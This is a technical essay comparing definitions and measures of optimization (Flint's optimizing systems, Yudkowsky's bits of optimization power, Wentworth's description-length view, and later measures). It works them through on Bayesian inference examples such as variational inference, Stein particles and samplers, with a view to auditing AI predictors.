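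An edit can now change the final answer. If the program has settled on yes and someone overwrites both probabilities with 20%, it moves to the other solution and stays there. Flint's definition allows this because the target set can have several members. Flint compares it to a ball in a valley with several low points, or to a tree that grows a different arrangement of branches after pruning. The program passes whether we count both solutions as targets or only the yes solution, but the basin is smaller if we count only yes.

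Sometimes it does not matter which target the program reaches. In a model that sorts data into ten unlabelled clusters, renumbering the clusters gives $10!$ (3,628,800) versions of the same solution. An edit that moves the program from one version to another changes nothing that a user would care about. In the two-question program, moving to a different target changes the prediction from yes to no. Flint's definition does not distinguish these cases because it does not measure how much the targets' predictions differ.

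Convergence can even make the approximation worse. Coordinate ascent updates one answer at a time, but a programmer might save time by updating both answers at once from their old values. Suppose the program starts with a 75% probability of yes for the first question and 25% for the second.

| Update | One at a time | Both at once |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% |
| 1 | 19%, 14% | 19%, 81% |
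| 2 | 11%, 9% | 86%, 14% |
| Long run | 8%, 8% | alternates between 92%, 8% and 8%, 92% |

Updating both at once raises the divergence from 1.5 nats to 2.7, while updating one at a time lowers it to 0.6. However, the pair of states that the simultaneous updates alternate between attracts every starting point that leans opposite ways on the two questions, and the program returns to that pair after moderate edits. The definition allows a system to loop among its targets, so this version also meets it. The model is a two-variable case of the Ising model, a grid of interacting two-valued variables that *Dynamics of coordinate ascent variational inference* (2020) uses to study how such updates behave over time. An auditor who tested only for convergence would not learn whether a program was approaching its posterior or stuck in a loop far from it.

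### Particles that settle together

Some methods combine a sampler's collection of points with the steady convergence of variational inference. In *Stein variational gradient descent*, which Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, introduced, the program stores $n$ points, called particles, and moves all of them at every step:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(x_j,x_i)\,\nabla\ln p(x_j) + \nabla_{x_j}k(x_j,x_i)\Big]$$

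The kernel $k$ measures how close two particles are. A common choice is $e^{-(x-x')^2/h}$, where $h$ sets the range over which particles influence each other. The first term in the brackets pushes a particle toward more probable values, using an average of the slopes at nearby particles, and the second pushes it away from its neighbours. The update again doesn't require the normalizing constant.

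The method is closely related to Langevin dynamics. Korba's *Sampling through Optimization of Divergences* describes both as steepest descent on the same KL divergence, with different measures of how far a distribution has moved. Random jitter keeps a Langevin walker away from the most probable value, while non-random repulsion does this for a Stein particle.

For the posterior $N(2,1)$ and $h = 4$, two particles settle at about 1.17 and 2.83, where the pull toward 2 balances the repulsion between them. Their mean is correct, but their variance is 0.69 instead of 1. A linear kernel can fix this. Liu and Wang (2018) proved in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent as Moment Matching* that such a kernel gives the exact mean and variance of a normal distribution. With it, two distinct particles can come to rest only at 1 and 3.

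If we overwrite the lower of the two particles with 10, it moves back down but ends at 2.83, and the other ends at 1.17. The target is defined for the pair, so neither particle has its own position to return to. Flint's definition easily covers this case because both positions are in the computer's memory. A single run of this computer satisfies the definition, unlike a single run of a computer with one Langevin walker.

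The one exception is moving a particle to exactly the other's position. The two then receive identical updates, so they never separate, and both settle at 2. This edit takes the system out of its basin even though it may be much smaller than moving a particle to 10. Langevin walkers separate immediately after the same edit because each receives its own random noise.

Liu and Wang point out that with one particle and a kernel like the one above, the repulsion disappears and the method becomes ordinary gradient ascent toward the most probable value. With more particles, the same code approximates the whole posterior. The program is an optimizing system in both cases, so Flint's definition does not distinguish searching for the best hypothesis from representing the uncertainty among all of them.

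### The same answer from a formula

None of this iteration is necessary for the posterior in the example. A prior is *conjugate* to a likelihood if the posterior always belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior, and a normal prior is conjugate to normal measurement errors. Bayes' rule then reduces to arithmetic. The posterior precision (one over the variance) is the sum of the precisions of the prior and the reading, and the posterior mean is their average weighted by precision:

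$$\text{mean} = \frac{0\times\tfrac12 + y\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12} = \frac{y}{2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12} = 1$$

For $y = 4$, a program halves the reading, outputs 2 and stops. It finds the exact maximum of the ELBO, which the gradient program only approaches, but it fails Flint's test. If we overwrite the output with 10 after the program stops, the output stays 10. If we corrupt an intermediate result, the output is wrong. *The ground of optimization* gives a similar description of most ordinary code, in which overwriting a variable has no effect, produces a wrong answer or causes a crash.

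The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this his main objection to Flint's definition. His example was a program that minimizes a convex function by differentiating it symbolically and solving algebraically for the point where the slope is zero. This is clearly optimization in the usual sense, but nothing moves gradually toward a target. Wentworth argued that the mathematical problem of maximizing a function does not involve time, so it would be surprising if a definition of optimization had to.

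One reply was that even the shortest program takes time to run, so its execution is a trajectory through physical configurations, from one in which the program has just started to one in which the answer is in memory. An objection to this reply was that the starting configurations might include none of the final ones, in which case the target set would not be a smaller part of the basin.

We can get around the rejoinder by expanding the basin to include computers that have finished running and hold the right answer. The reply then works, but the definition covers far too many programs. The output cell could contain any of about $2^{64}$ values before the program writes its answer and contains only one afterwards, so the basin is large and the target set is tiny. Changing the output cell before the final write also doesn't affect the result. However, a program that just sets a variable to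 zero meets this standard equally well, and would seem to optimize even more strongly if the variable were larger. Wentworth's objection therefore stands unless we are willing to call almost any program with a fixed output an optimizing system.

Another response is to accept that the formula is not an optimizer and describe it with a different word. One reader of Flint's essay suggested calling a process that finds the highest value a *maximizer* and keeping *optimizer* for one that improves a state step by step. The formula then maximizes the ELBO without optimizing it. This usage is consistent, but it makes being an optimizer irrelevant to how good the final answer is, which is awkward for anyone worried about what powerful systems can achieve.

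The formula differs very little from the gradient program. If we raise the step size from 0.1 to 1, the update becomes $m \leftarrow m + (2-m)$, which gives 2 from any starting point. The gradient program then reaches the answer in one step, and every later step writes 2 into the cell again. Putting the formula inside a loop gives the same behaviour. An edit to the output then lasts only until the next pass, so the looped formula passes the test, although the mathematics is unchanged.

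A program that does not iterate as a whole can still contain an iterative step. To compute the posterior standard deviation, for example, the program must take a square root, which it could do with Flint's gradient descent routine. While that routine runs, the computer contains an optimizing system whose target is a square root, but the surrounding program still fails if we corrupt its output. Wentworth concluded from cases like this that if an AI system solves small subproblems by iteration and combines the results in some other way, making the subproblem optimizers safe may not make the whole system safe.

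### A network trained to output the posterior

Most posteriors have no convenient formula. *Amortized* variational inference trains a neural network to take the data as input and output the parameters of an approximate posterior. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained network can be reused, with only one pass for each new dataset. Bouchard-Côté and colleagues list this approach among the methods that minimize the reverse KL divergence.

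The smallest network for the example has one weight, $w$, and outputs the mean $m = wy$. To train it, we simulate many values of $\theta$ from the prior and a reading for each, then adjust $w$ to raise the average ELBO. The simulated readings have a variance of 4, and the slope of the average ELBO is $4(0.5 - w)$. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes 40% of the remaining error, so the weight converges to 0.5. If we overwrite the weight with 3 during training, it returns to within 0.02 of 0.5 after ten steps. The computer that runs the training is therefore an optimizing system.

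After training, we freeze the weight and give the network the reading $y = 4$. It multiplies 4 by 0.5 and outputs 2, as the formula does. If we then overwrite the weight with 3, the network outputs 12 every time it gets this reading. *The ground of optimization* cites a feed-forward face-recognition network as an example of an AI system that is not an optimizing system, and the trained posterior network belongs in the same category.

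Real networks have many more weights and only approximate the posterior, often badly for data unlike their training data. They could also learn to run a search inside their layers, and a feed-forward architecture alone doesn't rule this out. Neither complication arises with a single weight, yet the classification still changes when training stops.

### One function, several verdicts

All of the following programs map the reading 4 to the posterior $N(2,1)$, either exactly or as closely as we like.

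| Implementation | What happens after someone overwrites the stored value | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the ELBO | $m$ returns to 2 | Yes |
| Formula, run once | The output stays wrong | No |
| Formula, in a loop | The next pass restores the output | Yes |
| Network during training | $w$ returns to 0.5 | Yes |
| Trained network, run once | The output stays wrong | No |

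Only the programs that pass keep correcting a stored quantity. An engineer who expects memory errors would therefore prefer the looped formula to the single run, and someone who wanted to sabotage the gradient program would have to change its data or code rather than its current estimate.

It is much less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a predictor steers the world. A developer could change the classification without changing any prediction, by replacing the gradient program with the formula. This matters in practice for designs like the Scientist AI. A version built on a trained network would fail Flint's test when in use, whereas one built on a sampler might pass, depending on how much time outside the target set we tolerate.

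Flint could fairly object that the table covers only what happens inside the computer, while the definition is about complete systems. Suppose the unknown $\theta$ is how many degrees a room is below its desired temperature, and a heater runs harder when the posterior mean is higher. If the computer applies the formula once to each new reading, the room warms up again after someone opens and closes a window. The room, heater and computer together form an optimizing system, although the inference program fails the test by itself. The whole would still be an optimizing system if the computer used gradient ascent instead of the formula, provided that the ascent had time to converge between readings.

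That still does not tell us whether the inference program is an optimizer. Flint rejects such questions about components. In Flint's example, a person trying to make money is part of an optimizing system and could not succeed without a liver, but it doesn't follow that the liver is optimizing for money. This is a problem for the auditor because an AI company usually delivers the component and lets the customer decide what to connect it to.

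## Optimization power in bits for a single sampled hypothesis

Flint's definition classified programs with the same output differently because it depends on how they run. Yudkowsky's measure depends only on the result, so a formula and a gradient program that return the same answer get the same score.

The measure needs three inputs: an outcome, an ordering that ranks the possible outcomes, and a baseline distribution that gives each outcome's probability in the absence of optimization. The optimization power of an outcome $x$ is

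$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{an outcome that ranks at least as high as } x)$$

Each extra bit halves the baseline's chance of doing as well. In the earlier post *Optimization*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an optimizer with 20 bits of power, which can hit a one-in-a-million target.

### Scores on the running example

Yudkowsky's definition applies directly to samplers, although he does not discuss them. The outcome is the single hypothesis a program returns. We can rank the 1,024 hypotheses by posterior probability and use the uniform prior as the baseline.

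No other hypothesis is as good as $h_1$, so $h_1$ scores $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits. Each of the sixteen hypotheses $h_2$ to $h_{17}$ has 17 hypotheses at least as good as it, counting itself, so it scores $\log_2(1{,}024/17) = 5.9$ bits. The other 1,007 tie for last place and score 0, because every hypothesis is at least as good as they are.

A sampler returns different hypotheses on different runs. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* handles uncertain outcomes by averaging the score over them. For an exact posterior sampler, the average is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5.9 + 0.1 \times 0 = 7.4$ bits. A search that always returns $h_1$ scores 10 bits, and a random draw from the prior averages 0.1.

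These scores do not measure how good the inference is. The variational method from the first section gave $h_1$ a probability of 0.82 instead of the correct 0.5, and a draw from that approximation averages 8.2 bits. That is higher than the average for a draw from the correct distribution, because the approximation returns the top hypothesis more often.

The score can even fall while the inference improves. A Metropolis chain that starts at $h_1$ scores 10 bits before its first step. Its average score falls to 8.7 bits after 355 steps and 7.4 after 2,000, while its distribution keeps getting closer to the posterior.

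### Doing nothing can score 1.44 bits

The prior draw, which does no optimization, scores as low as 0.1 bits only because 1,007 hypotheses tie for last place. If no two hypotheses had the same posterior probability, the $k$th best would score $\log_2(1{,}024/k)$, and a random draw would average 1.44 bits.

We can derive this figure exactly for a continuous baseline with no ties:

1. Let $U$ be the baseline's chance of doing at least as well as the outcome.
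2. If the outcome itself comes from the baseline, $U$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The outcome lands in the top 10% one time in ten, in the top 1% one time in a hundred, and so on.
3. The score is $-\log_2 U$, so it exceeds $b$ bits with probability $2^{-b}$.
4. The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the integral of its chance of exceeding $b$:

$$\int_0^\infty 2^{-b}\,db = \frac{1}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44 \text{ bits}$$

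Statisticians have the same result under another name. A P-value is the chance, if some hypothesis is true, of a test result at least as extreme as the observed one. The *S-value* is the negative base-2 logarithm of the P-value. *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science* explains it with coin tosses. A result with an S-value of 10 is as surprising as ten heads in a row from a fair coin. According to *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values* (2020), the S-value averages 1.443 bits when the tested hypothesis is true and the P-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Yudkowsky's measure is an S-value for the hypothesis that no optimizer is present.

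The measure therefore has no natural zero. The worst possible outcome scores 0, and a random draw from the prior averages between 0 and 1.44 bits, depending on how many outcomes tie. A program designed to avoid the best seventeen hypotheses scores 0, barely below the prior draw's average of 0.1. Without ties, a program that always returns the hypothesis 38% of the way down the ranking scores 1.40 bits, which is less than the prior draw's average of 1.44 even though the program beats a random draw 62% of the time.

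This matters most when we add scores together, as statisticians do with S-values from independent sources. A hundred random draws without ties have an expected total of 144 bits, far more than the 10 bits for finding $h_1$ once, so we can interpret the total from a hundred draws only by comparing it with this baseline.

One remedy is to measure changes in a system's state in bits, as Dovetail's *Optimization* does, so that staying in the same state scores 0 and moving to a worse one scores below 0. A chain that moves from $h_{500}$ to $h_2$ gains 5.9 bits. It gains another 4.1 if it goes on to $h_1$, and loses all 10 when it returns to one of the poor hypotheses. Once the chain has converged, its gains and losses cancel on average. By this measure, the chain optimizes during burn-in and then stops optimizing, even though the program keeps doing the same thing.

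### Choosing the baseline

The baseline describes what would happen without optimization, and we have to choose what that includes. We used the prior, but we could instead use the posterior, which is the distribution anyone with the data would get by calculating correctly. $h_1$ then scores 1 bit, because half of the baseline probability is on hypotheses at least as good, and each of the sixteen scores 0.15 bits.

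| Source of the hypothesis | Average bits, prior as baseline | Average bits, posterior as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from the prior | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| Exact posterior sampler | 7.4 | 0.56 |
| Draw from the variational approximation | 8.2 | 0.82 |
| Search that always returns $h_1$ | 10 | 1 |

When the posterior is the baseline, the sampler's score of 0.56 bits is exactly the score for doing nothing, because the sampler is drawing from the baseline.

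*Measuring Optimization Power* says that people make this kind of switch all the time. If a solution is obvious to us, an equally good one does not seem improbable, so we give little credit for finding it. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason people in 2008 said AI had made no progress, because they were measuring it against a baseline that already included human intelligence.

The score also depends on which outcomes we count as possible. One commenter on the post complained that the measure seems to be mostly a function of the size of the problem space. We can check this by adding 1,024 hypotheses that the data rule out completely. The posterior over the original hypotheses stays the same, and the sampler never returns the new ones. However, every original hypothesis scores one bit more, so the sampler's average rises from 7.4 to 8.4 bits.

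An uninformed baseline can also favour candidates with low *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them, instead of giving every candidate the same probability. If $h_1$ were simple enough to have a baseline probability of 1/8, finding it would score 3 bits instead of 10. Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* that the best solutions to a problem are, under certain conditions, more likely to be simple, and that drawing candidates at random, with simple ones more likely, may be an effective way to optimize. Such draws could therefore count as successful optimization against the uniform baseline, but as no optimization against the one that favours simplicity.

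A related objection is that the score depends on what the observer knows. Someone who knows the sampler's random seed can predict its output with certainty, and if that prediction is the baseline, the output scores 0 bits. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a critic found it odd that learning how an optimizer works should make its output less optimized. Alex Altair, who wrote Dovetail's reference pages on optimization, replied that the baseline deliberately excludes the optimizer. The score measures how surprised we would be if we believed that no optimizer was present, whatever we actually believe. The critic still objected that a fact about the world shouldn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Altair answered that the bits measure optimization without defining it, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

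Altair's reply works well when we know what would happen without the system. Without a heater, a room cools toward the outdoor temperature, so we can measure how much warmer the heater keeps it. But if we take away a sampler, the output cell is empty, and there is no hypothesis to rank. Another participant in the same discussion argued that finding the right default distribution is basically the entire problem. This seems correct for samplers, because the choice between 7.4 bits and 0.56 bits depends only on the default distribution.

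### A high score as evidence of an optimizer

Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimization process. A commenter objected that this repeats a common mistake with P-values. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though the chance of doing that well without one is only 1 in 1,024.

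Similarly, suppose an unknown program in the running example returns $h_2$, which scores 5.9 bits. It cannot be the search, which always returns $h_1$. The exact sampler returns $h_2$ with probability 0.025 and the prior draw with probability 1/1,024, so this output is about 26 times as likely under the sampler. If the program instead returns one of the poor hypotheses, the score is 0, and the output is about 10 times as likely under the prior draw as under the sampler. To identify the program, we need to know how likely each candidate was to produce the particular output, which the score does not tell us.

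### Choosing the ordering afterwards

Suppose a random draw from the prior returns $h_{731}$, one of the poor hypotheses. If we then declare that $h_{731}$ ranks first, the draw scores 10 bits. We can give any output of any process the maximum score this way, and with a continuous baseline that score is infinite. In a comment on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson raised the general worry that we can explain any behaviour as optimizing something unless we restrict the possible preferences.

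Yudkowsky answers that calling something an optimizer has to shorten our description of what it does. The total length includes the description of its goal and power, so the goal has to save more bits than it takes to state. Naming $h_{731}$ as the goal takes 10 bits, because there are 1,024 hypotheses to choose from, and saves the 10 bits we would otherwise need to report the output. The claim that there is an optimizer at all takes additional bits, so the full description is longer than a report of the output alone.

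The calculation changes if we observe the search on twenty datasets. Reporting the twenty outputs separately takes 200 bits. If we already have the datasets, the sentence "it returns the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability" replaces all twenty outputs and lets us predict the output for a twenty-first dataset. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admits that for a single problem, stating the goal may save little compared with stating the output.

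Repetition alone is not enough either. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by saying that it *wants* to. Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description that avoids talking about optimization. The sampler fails this condition because "it draws from the posterior" predicts that it will return a poor hypothesis in a tenth of its runs, while "it tries to return the most probable hypothesis" does not explain those results.

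Altair reaches a similar conclusion through Bayes' rule in *Draft: Detecting optimization*. A fair coin is as likely to produce twenty heads as any other particular sequence of twenty tosses, yet twenty heads make us suspect a trick because we already gave some probability to coins that always land heads. If one coin in a thousand is like that, twenty heads make the trick coin about 1,000 times more probable than a fair one. A coin could also be built to produce some particular jumble of heads and tails, but its prior probability is so tiny that it remains improbable even after we see that jumble. Altair proposes giving simpler explanations a higher prior probability, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program. An ordering that someone invents to put $h_{731}$ on top would then have a very low prior probability.

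Ranking hypotheses by posterior probability is simple, and we can state the ranking before the program runs, so it is not an invention of this kind. The remaining question is whether the ranking has to be anyone's preference.

### Orderings without preferences

Yudkowsky describes the ordering as the optimizer's preferences. Altair's framework doesn't require the ordering to represent preferences, or any part of the system to be an optimizer. In *Order-theoretic optimization*, an ordering is any consistent way of ranking a system's states, and the system optimizes if it moves up the ranking over time. For example, a ball rolling downhill has no preferences, but it moves up an ordering that ranks low positions first.

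Altair reserves utility functions, which measure how much better one state is than another, for agents. Suppose the states rank A, B, C, D, E from worst to best, and we must choose between a gamble that gives B with probability 30% and D with 70%, and one that gives A with 40% and E with 60%. The ranking alone can't settle the choice, because it depends on how much better E is than D. Anything that chooses between uncertain outcomes needs this information, but gradient descent only needs to find the direction in which its objective improves.

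This lets us use the posterior ordering without claiming that a sampler has $h_1$ as a goal, but it discards the probability ratios that the sampler uses. The Metropolis walk accepts a move from $h_1$ to $h_2$ one time in twenty because $h_2$ is twenty times less probable. If each of the sixteen were 99% as probable as $h_1$, the walk would accept the move almost every time, but $h_2$ would still score 5.9 bits.

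Dropping preferences also makes the measure less useful to the auditor. Ranking hypotheses by posterior probability and ranking room temperatures by comfort are equally valid orderings, so the formula gives the same 10 bits to a predictor that finds the best explanation and a heater that hits a one-in-a-thousand temperature.

### Effort and the number of trials

The score doesn't depend on how much work a program did. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if evaluations, time and resources don't count, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. In the running example, a program that checks all 1,024 hypotheses and returns the best one gets the maximum of 10 bits. With 300 yes-or-no questions, the same method would also get the maximum score, but it would have to check 2^300 hypotheses, which is too many to finish in practice.

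Comparing two samplers that differ only in speed isolates the effect of effort. Both start at one of the poor hypotheses. The fast chain makes a proposal at every step, and after 4,000 steps its distribution is almost exactly the posterior. The slow chain makes one only at every hundredth step, so it takes 400,000 steps to get equally close. Their samples are then equally good, averaging 7.4 bits.

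This is the right result for the auditor, since the two programs return the same hypotheses with the same probabilities, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which program is better designed.

Yudkowsky's first suggestion was to divide the bits by the resources used and call the result intelligence. This separates the two chains, because the fast one gets a hundred times as many bits per step. However, a sampler scores best on this measure if it stops after one step. The walk accepts any proposal when it starts from a poor hypothesis, so its first step is a draw from the prior. That step averages 0.1 bits, about 55 times the fast chain's average per step over 4,000 steps.

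Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that it was "handwaving". Yudkowsky gave the example of one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but the second is probably much better designed. Dovetail uses "bits" for the amount of optimization and reserves "optimization power" for the amount per unit time, as physicists distinguish energy from power. This makes the vocabulary clearer, but the one-step sampler still scores better when optimization is measured as a rate.

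Yudkowsky's fallback, comparing performance with the same resources, works better here, even if it only ranks some pairs of systems and gives no single number. If both chains stop after 4,000 steps, the fast one averages 7.4 bits, while the slow one has evaluated only 40 proposals and averages 2.9 bits. If both stop after 400,000 steps, they tie.

A discussion under *How to measure optimisation power* reached a similar conclusion. One side argued that the measure already accounts for resources because it scores what a system achieves. For example, an AI that someone will smash in a year gets nothing from an exhaustive search that takes longer. The other side replied that running the same search for ten minutes and for ten years would then give different scores, so the metric isn't well defined until someone specifies the limits. Both points hold if we score a particular program on a particular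 machine with a particular deadline, rather than an algorithm in general.

Two problems can still differ greatly in difficulty even if a random guess is equally unlikely to solve either. A commenter in the same discussion compared subtraction with *satisfiability*, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. We can set up the two tasks so that a random guess has the same chance of success. A pocket calculator doing subtraction then scores as many bits as a program that solves satisfiability, for which no known method is always fast.

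Another commenter, under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, asked about printing ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two of the $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ possible outputs succeed, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. That is more than for printing a pleasant song of the same length, even though a few lines of code can print the repeated digit. Yudkowsky replied that the task looks easy because a person sees the short program at once, and that the real work is thinking of that program. A machine that could only submit random strings and learn whether each one passed would take longer to produce the repeated digit than the song.

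## Measures that score a whole distribution

Yudkowsky's measure scores one hypothesis at a time, but we cannot tell from a single hypothesis whether a sampler works. In the running example, a correct sampler returns one of the 1,007 poor hypotheses in a tenth of its runs, and a sampler that never returned one would be faulty. We have to look at how often the sampler returns each hypothesis over many runs.

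Averaging the scores doesn't solve this. Suppose a faulty sampler returns $h_1$ in half of its runs, $h_2$ in 40% and $h_{500}$ in the other 10%. Its average is 7.4 bits, the same as the correct sampler's, because it returns each rank as often as the correct sampler does. Anyone who relied on the faulty sampler would think $h_2$ sixteen times as probable as it is and would rule out $h_3$, which is just as probable as $h_2$.

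### Information gain

The simplest way to score a whole distribution is to measure how far it has moved from the prior. The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is called the *information gain*. In the running example, the three groups of hypotheses contribute

$$D(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior}) = 0.5\log_2 512 + 0.4\log_2 25.6 + 0.1\log_2 0.102 = 4.5 + 1.87 - 0.33 = 6.04 \text{ bits}$$

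Each logarithm contains the ratio of a hypothesis's posterior to prior probability. Certainty in $h_1$ would score 10 bits. The difference of 3.96 bits is the entropy of the posterior, which measures the uncertainty remaining after the data.

Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, information gain has a natural zero, because a program that returns draws from the prior scores 0. But both measures rise by one bit if we double the list of hypotheses by adding ones that the data rule out.

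More seriously, information gain counts movement in any direction. Certainty in $h_{500}$ scores 10 bits, the same as certainty in $h_1$. The faulty sampler scores 8.64 bits, more than the correct one. To tell good movement from bad, we need a target as well as a starting point.

### Expected utility as description length

John Wentworth proposed one way to supply the target in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021). The idea comes from coding theory. If outcomes follow a distribution $M$, the most efficient code uses $-\log_2 M(x)$ bits for outcome $x$, so that common outcomes get short descriptions. If the outcomes really follow some other distribution $q$, the average description length is the *cross-entropy*:

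$$H(q, M) = -\sum_x q(x)\log_2 M(x)$$

Wentworth showed that maximizing any expected utility is the same as minimizing a cross-entropy. For a utility function $u$ on a finite set of outcomes, the argument has three steps.

1. Define a distribution that favours outcomes with high utility: $M(x) = 2^{u(x)}/S$, where $S$ is the sum of $2^{u}$ over all outcomes.
2. The description length of $x$ is then $-\log_2 M(x) = \log_2 S - u(x)$.
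3. Averaging over $q$ gives $H(q,M) = \log_2 S - \mathbb{E}_q[u]$. Since $S$ does not depend on $q$, each extra unit of expected utility shortens the average description by one bit.

Someone who wants a house, for example, wants a world that is short to describe in a code designed for worlds with houses.

These bits do not measure how hard a target is to hit. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagined disliking a random quarter of $2^{100}$ possible states and liking the rest equally. Specifying a liked state takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, however strong the dislike. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* adds that the bits saved are just relabeled units of utility. Doubling every utility doubles the number of bits saved, although the preferences are the same.

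We can apply the equivalence to inference by using the base-two logarithm of the posterior probability as the utility, which makes $M$ the posterior. Cross-entropy splits into two parts, $H(q,M) = H(q) + D(q\,\|\,M)$, where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$.

| Distribution $q$ | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Divergence from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 13.16 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Posterior | 3.96 | 3.96 | 0 |
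| Variational approximation ($a \approx 0.82$) | 3.21 | 2.50 | 0.71 |
| Certainty in $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Putting all the probability on $h_1$ gives the lowest cross-entropy, because cross-entropy is an average of description lengths and $h_1$ has the shortest, at 1 bit. The variational approximation also has a lower cross-entropy than the posterior. A program that started at the posterior, which is the correct answer, would therefore move away from it to maximize this expected utility.

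### The entropy term

The last column of the table equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy, and it is lowest at the posterior. Only the entropy term distinguishes inferring the posterior from maximizing its logarithm. Like the jitter applied to the walkers in Langevin dynamics, it prevents collapse onto the most probable value. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (Khan, 2025) writes the variational objective in the same form, as an average loss minus an entropy.

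Suppose we start with all the probability on $h_1$ and move 0.1% of it to $h_2$. This raises the cross-entropy by 0.004 bits, since $h_2$ takes 4.32 bits more to describe than $h_1$. It also raises the entropy by 0.011 bits, so the divergence falls. Each further transfer of the same size adds less entropy than the one before. The divergence stops falling when $h_2$ has one twentieth of the probability of $h_1$, which is their ratio in the posterior.

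The posterior has long been known to solve this optimization problem. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) traces the finite case to an exercise in a 1959 book by Solomon Kullback and the general case to Donsker and Varadhan (1976), and credits Arnold Zellner (1988) with rediscovering the result in statistics.

Wentworth points out that the two objectives agree when the entropy cannot change. Among all distributions with exactly 3.96 bits of entropy, the posterior has the lowest cross-entropy. Wentworth also describes how to hold the entropy fixed by counting more things as part of the outcome. For example, if we can choose whether a coin or a die determines the result, we toss the coin and roll the die either way and record both.

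In a sampler, the bits from the random number generator correspond to the coin and the die. A search that always returns $h_1$ could draw the same bits and ignore them. If we count these bits as part of the outcome, both programs have the same entropy, and we can compare them by KL divergence alone. The search now scores better, with a divergence of 1 bit against the sampler's 3.96, because the enlarged target treats the random bits as independent of the hypothesis, while in a sampler they determine it. The entropy term therefore favours the posterior only if we leave the random bits out of the outcome.

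### Requirements that lead back to expected utility

Wentworth's bits change when we rescale the utility function, and Yudkowsky's ignore how much better one outcome is than another. In *Optimisation Measures*, the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and a co-author asked whether any measure could avoid both faults. The measure would take a baseline distribution, an achieved distribution and a utility function, and return a number. They wanted it to meet seven requirements:

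1. It changes continuously with all three inputs.
2. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant leaves it unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to every utility leaves it unchanged.
4. It is zero whenever the achieved distribution has the same expected utility as the baseline.
5. It is higher whenever expected utility is higher (*strict monotonicity*).
6. The score of a mixture of two distributions is the corresponding average of their scores (*convex-linearity*).
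7. It is "interesting and not weird".

They proved that a measure meets the first six requirements only if it is the expectation of a rescaled version of the original utility. Convex-linearity means that a distribution's score is an average of scores for individual outcomes. Strict monotonicity requires these averages to rank all distributions as expected utility does. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the individual scores equal the utility up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. The fourth requirement fixes the constant, leaving only the scale factor free.

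One option in the post is to divide the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. With the log posterior as the utility and $h_1$ and $h_{500}$ as the fixed outcomes, the posterior scores 0.75 and certainty in $h_1$ scores 0.99. Other scale factors change the numbers but not their order. This is a correct measure of something, but the post considers it uninteresting because it adds very little to expected utility. The post calls the theorem moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven requirements. The theorem doesn't strictly prove this, because the seventh requirement is informal and a cleverly chosen scale factor might still be useful.

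The fifth requirement is a problem for inference because any measure that meets it must rank certainty in $h_1$ above the posterior when the utility is the log posterior. Yudkowsky's measure does not meet this requirement. In the post's counterexample, three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3 but scores 0.58 bits, while an even gamble between the worst and the best has an expected utility of 2 and scores 0.79 bits.

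A commenter questioned whether we should want strict monotonicity. Suppose someone who wants money can take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The robbery seems to take more optimization even though it brings in less. One reply was that we might want to credit only *useful* optimization. The same disagreement arises over the posterior. Reporting that $h_1$ has a 50% chance requires the denominator of Bayes' rule, which a search for the best hypothesis never needs. Yet the search scores higher on a measure that counts only the expected log posterior.

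### Least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity but keeps the first five requirements. It defines *disturbance* as how much an action changes the baseline distribution, regardless of anyone's goals. The amount of optimization is the least disturbance that could have produced a result at least as good. If a program changes the distribution a great deal but a small change would have done equally well, most of the disturbance does not count as optimization.

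*Optimisation Measures* uses KL divergence for disturbance. Write $p$ for the baseline and $p_a$ for the achieved distribution. When expected utility goes up, the score is

$$\min_{p'} D(p\,\|\,p') \quad\text{over all } p' \text{ with } \mathbb{E}_{p'}[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u]$$

When expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore the original level. We need only the positive part here because updating on data never lowers the expected log-likelihood, as we prove in the next subsection.

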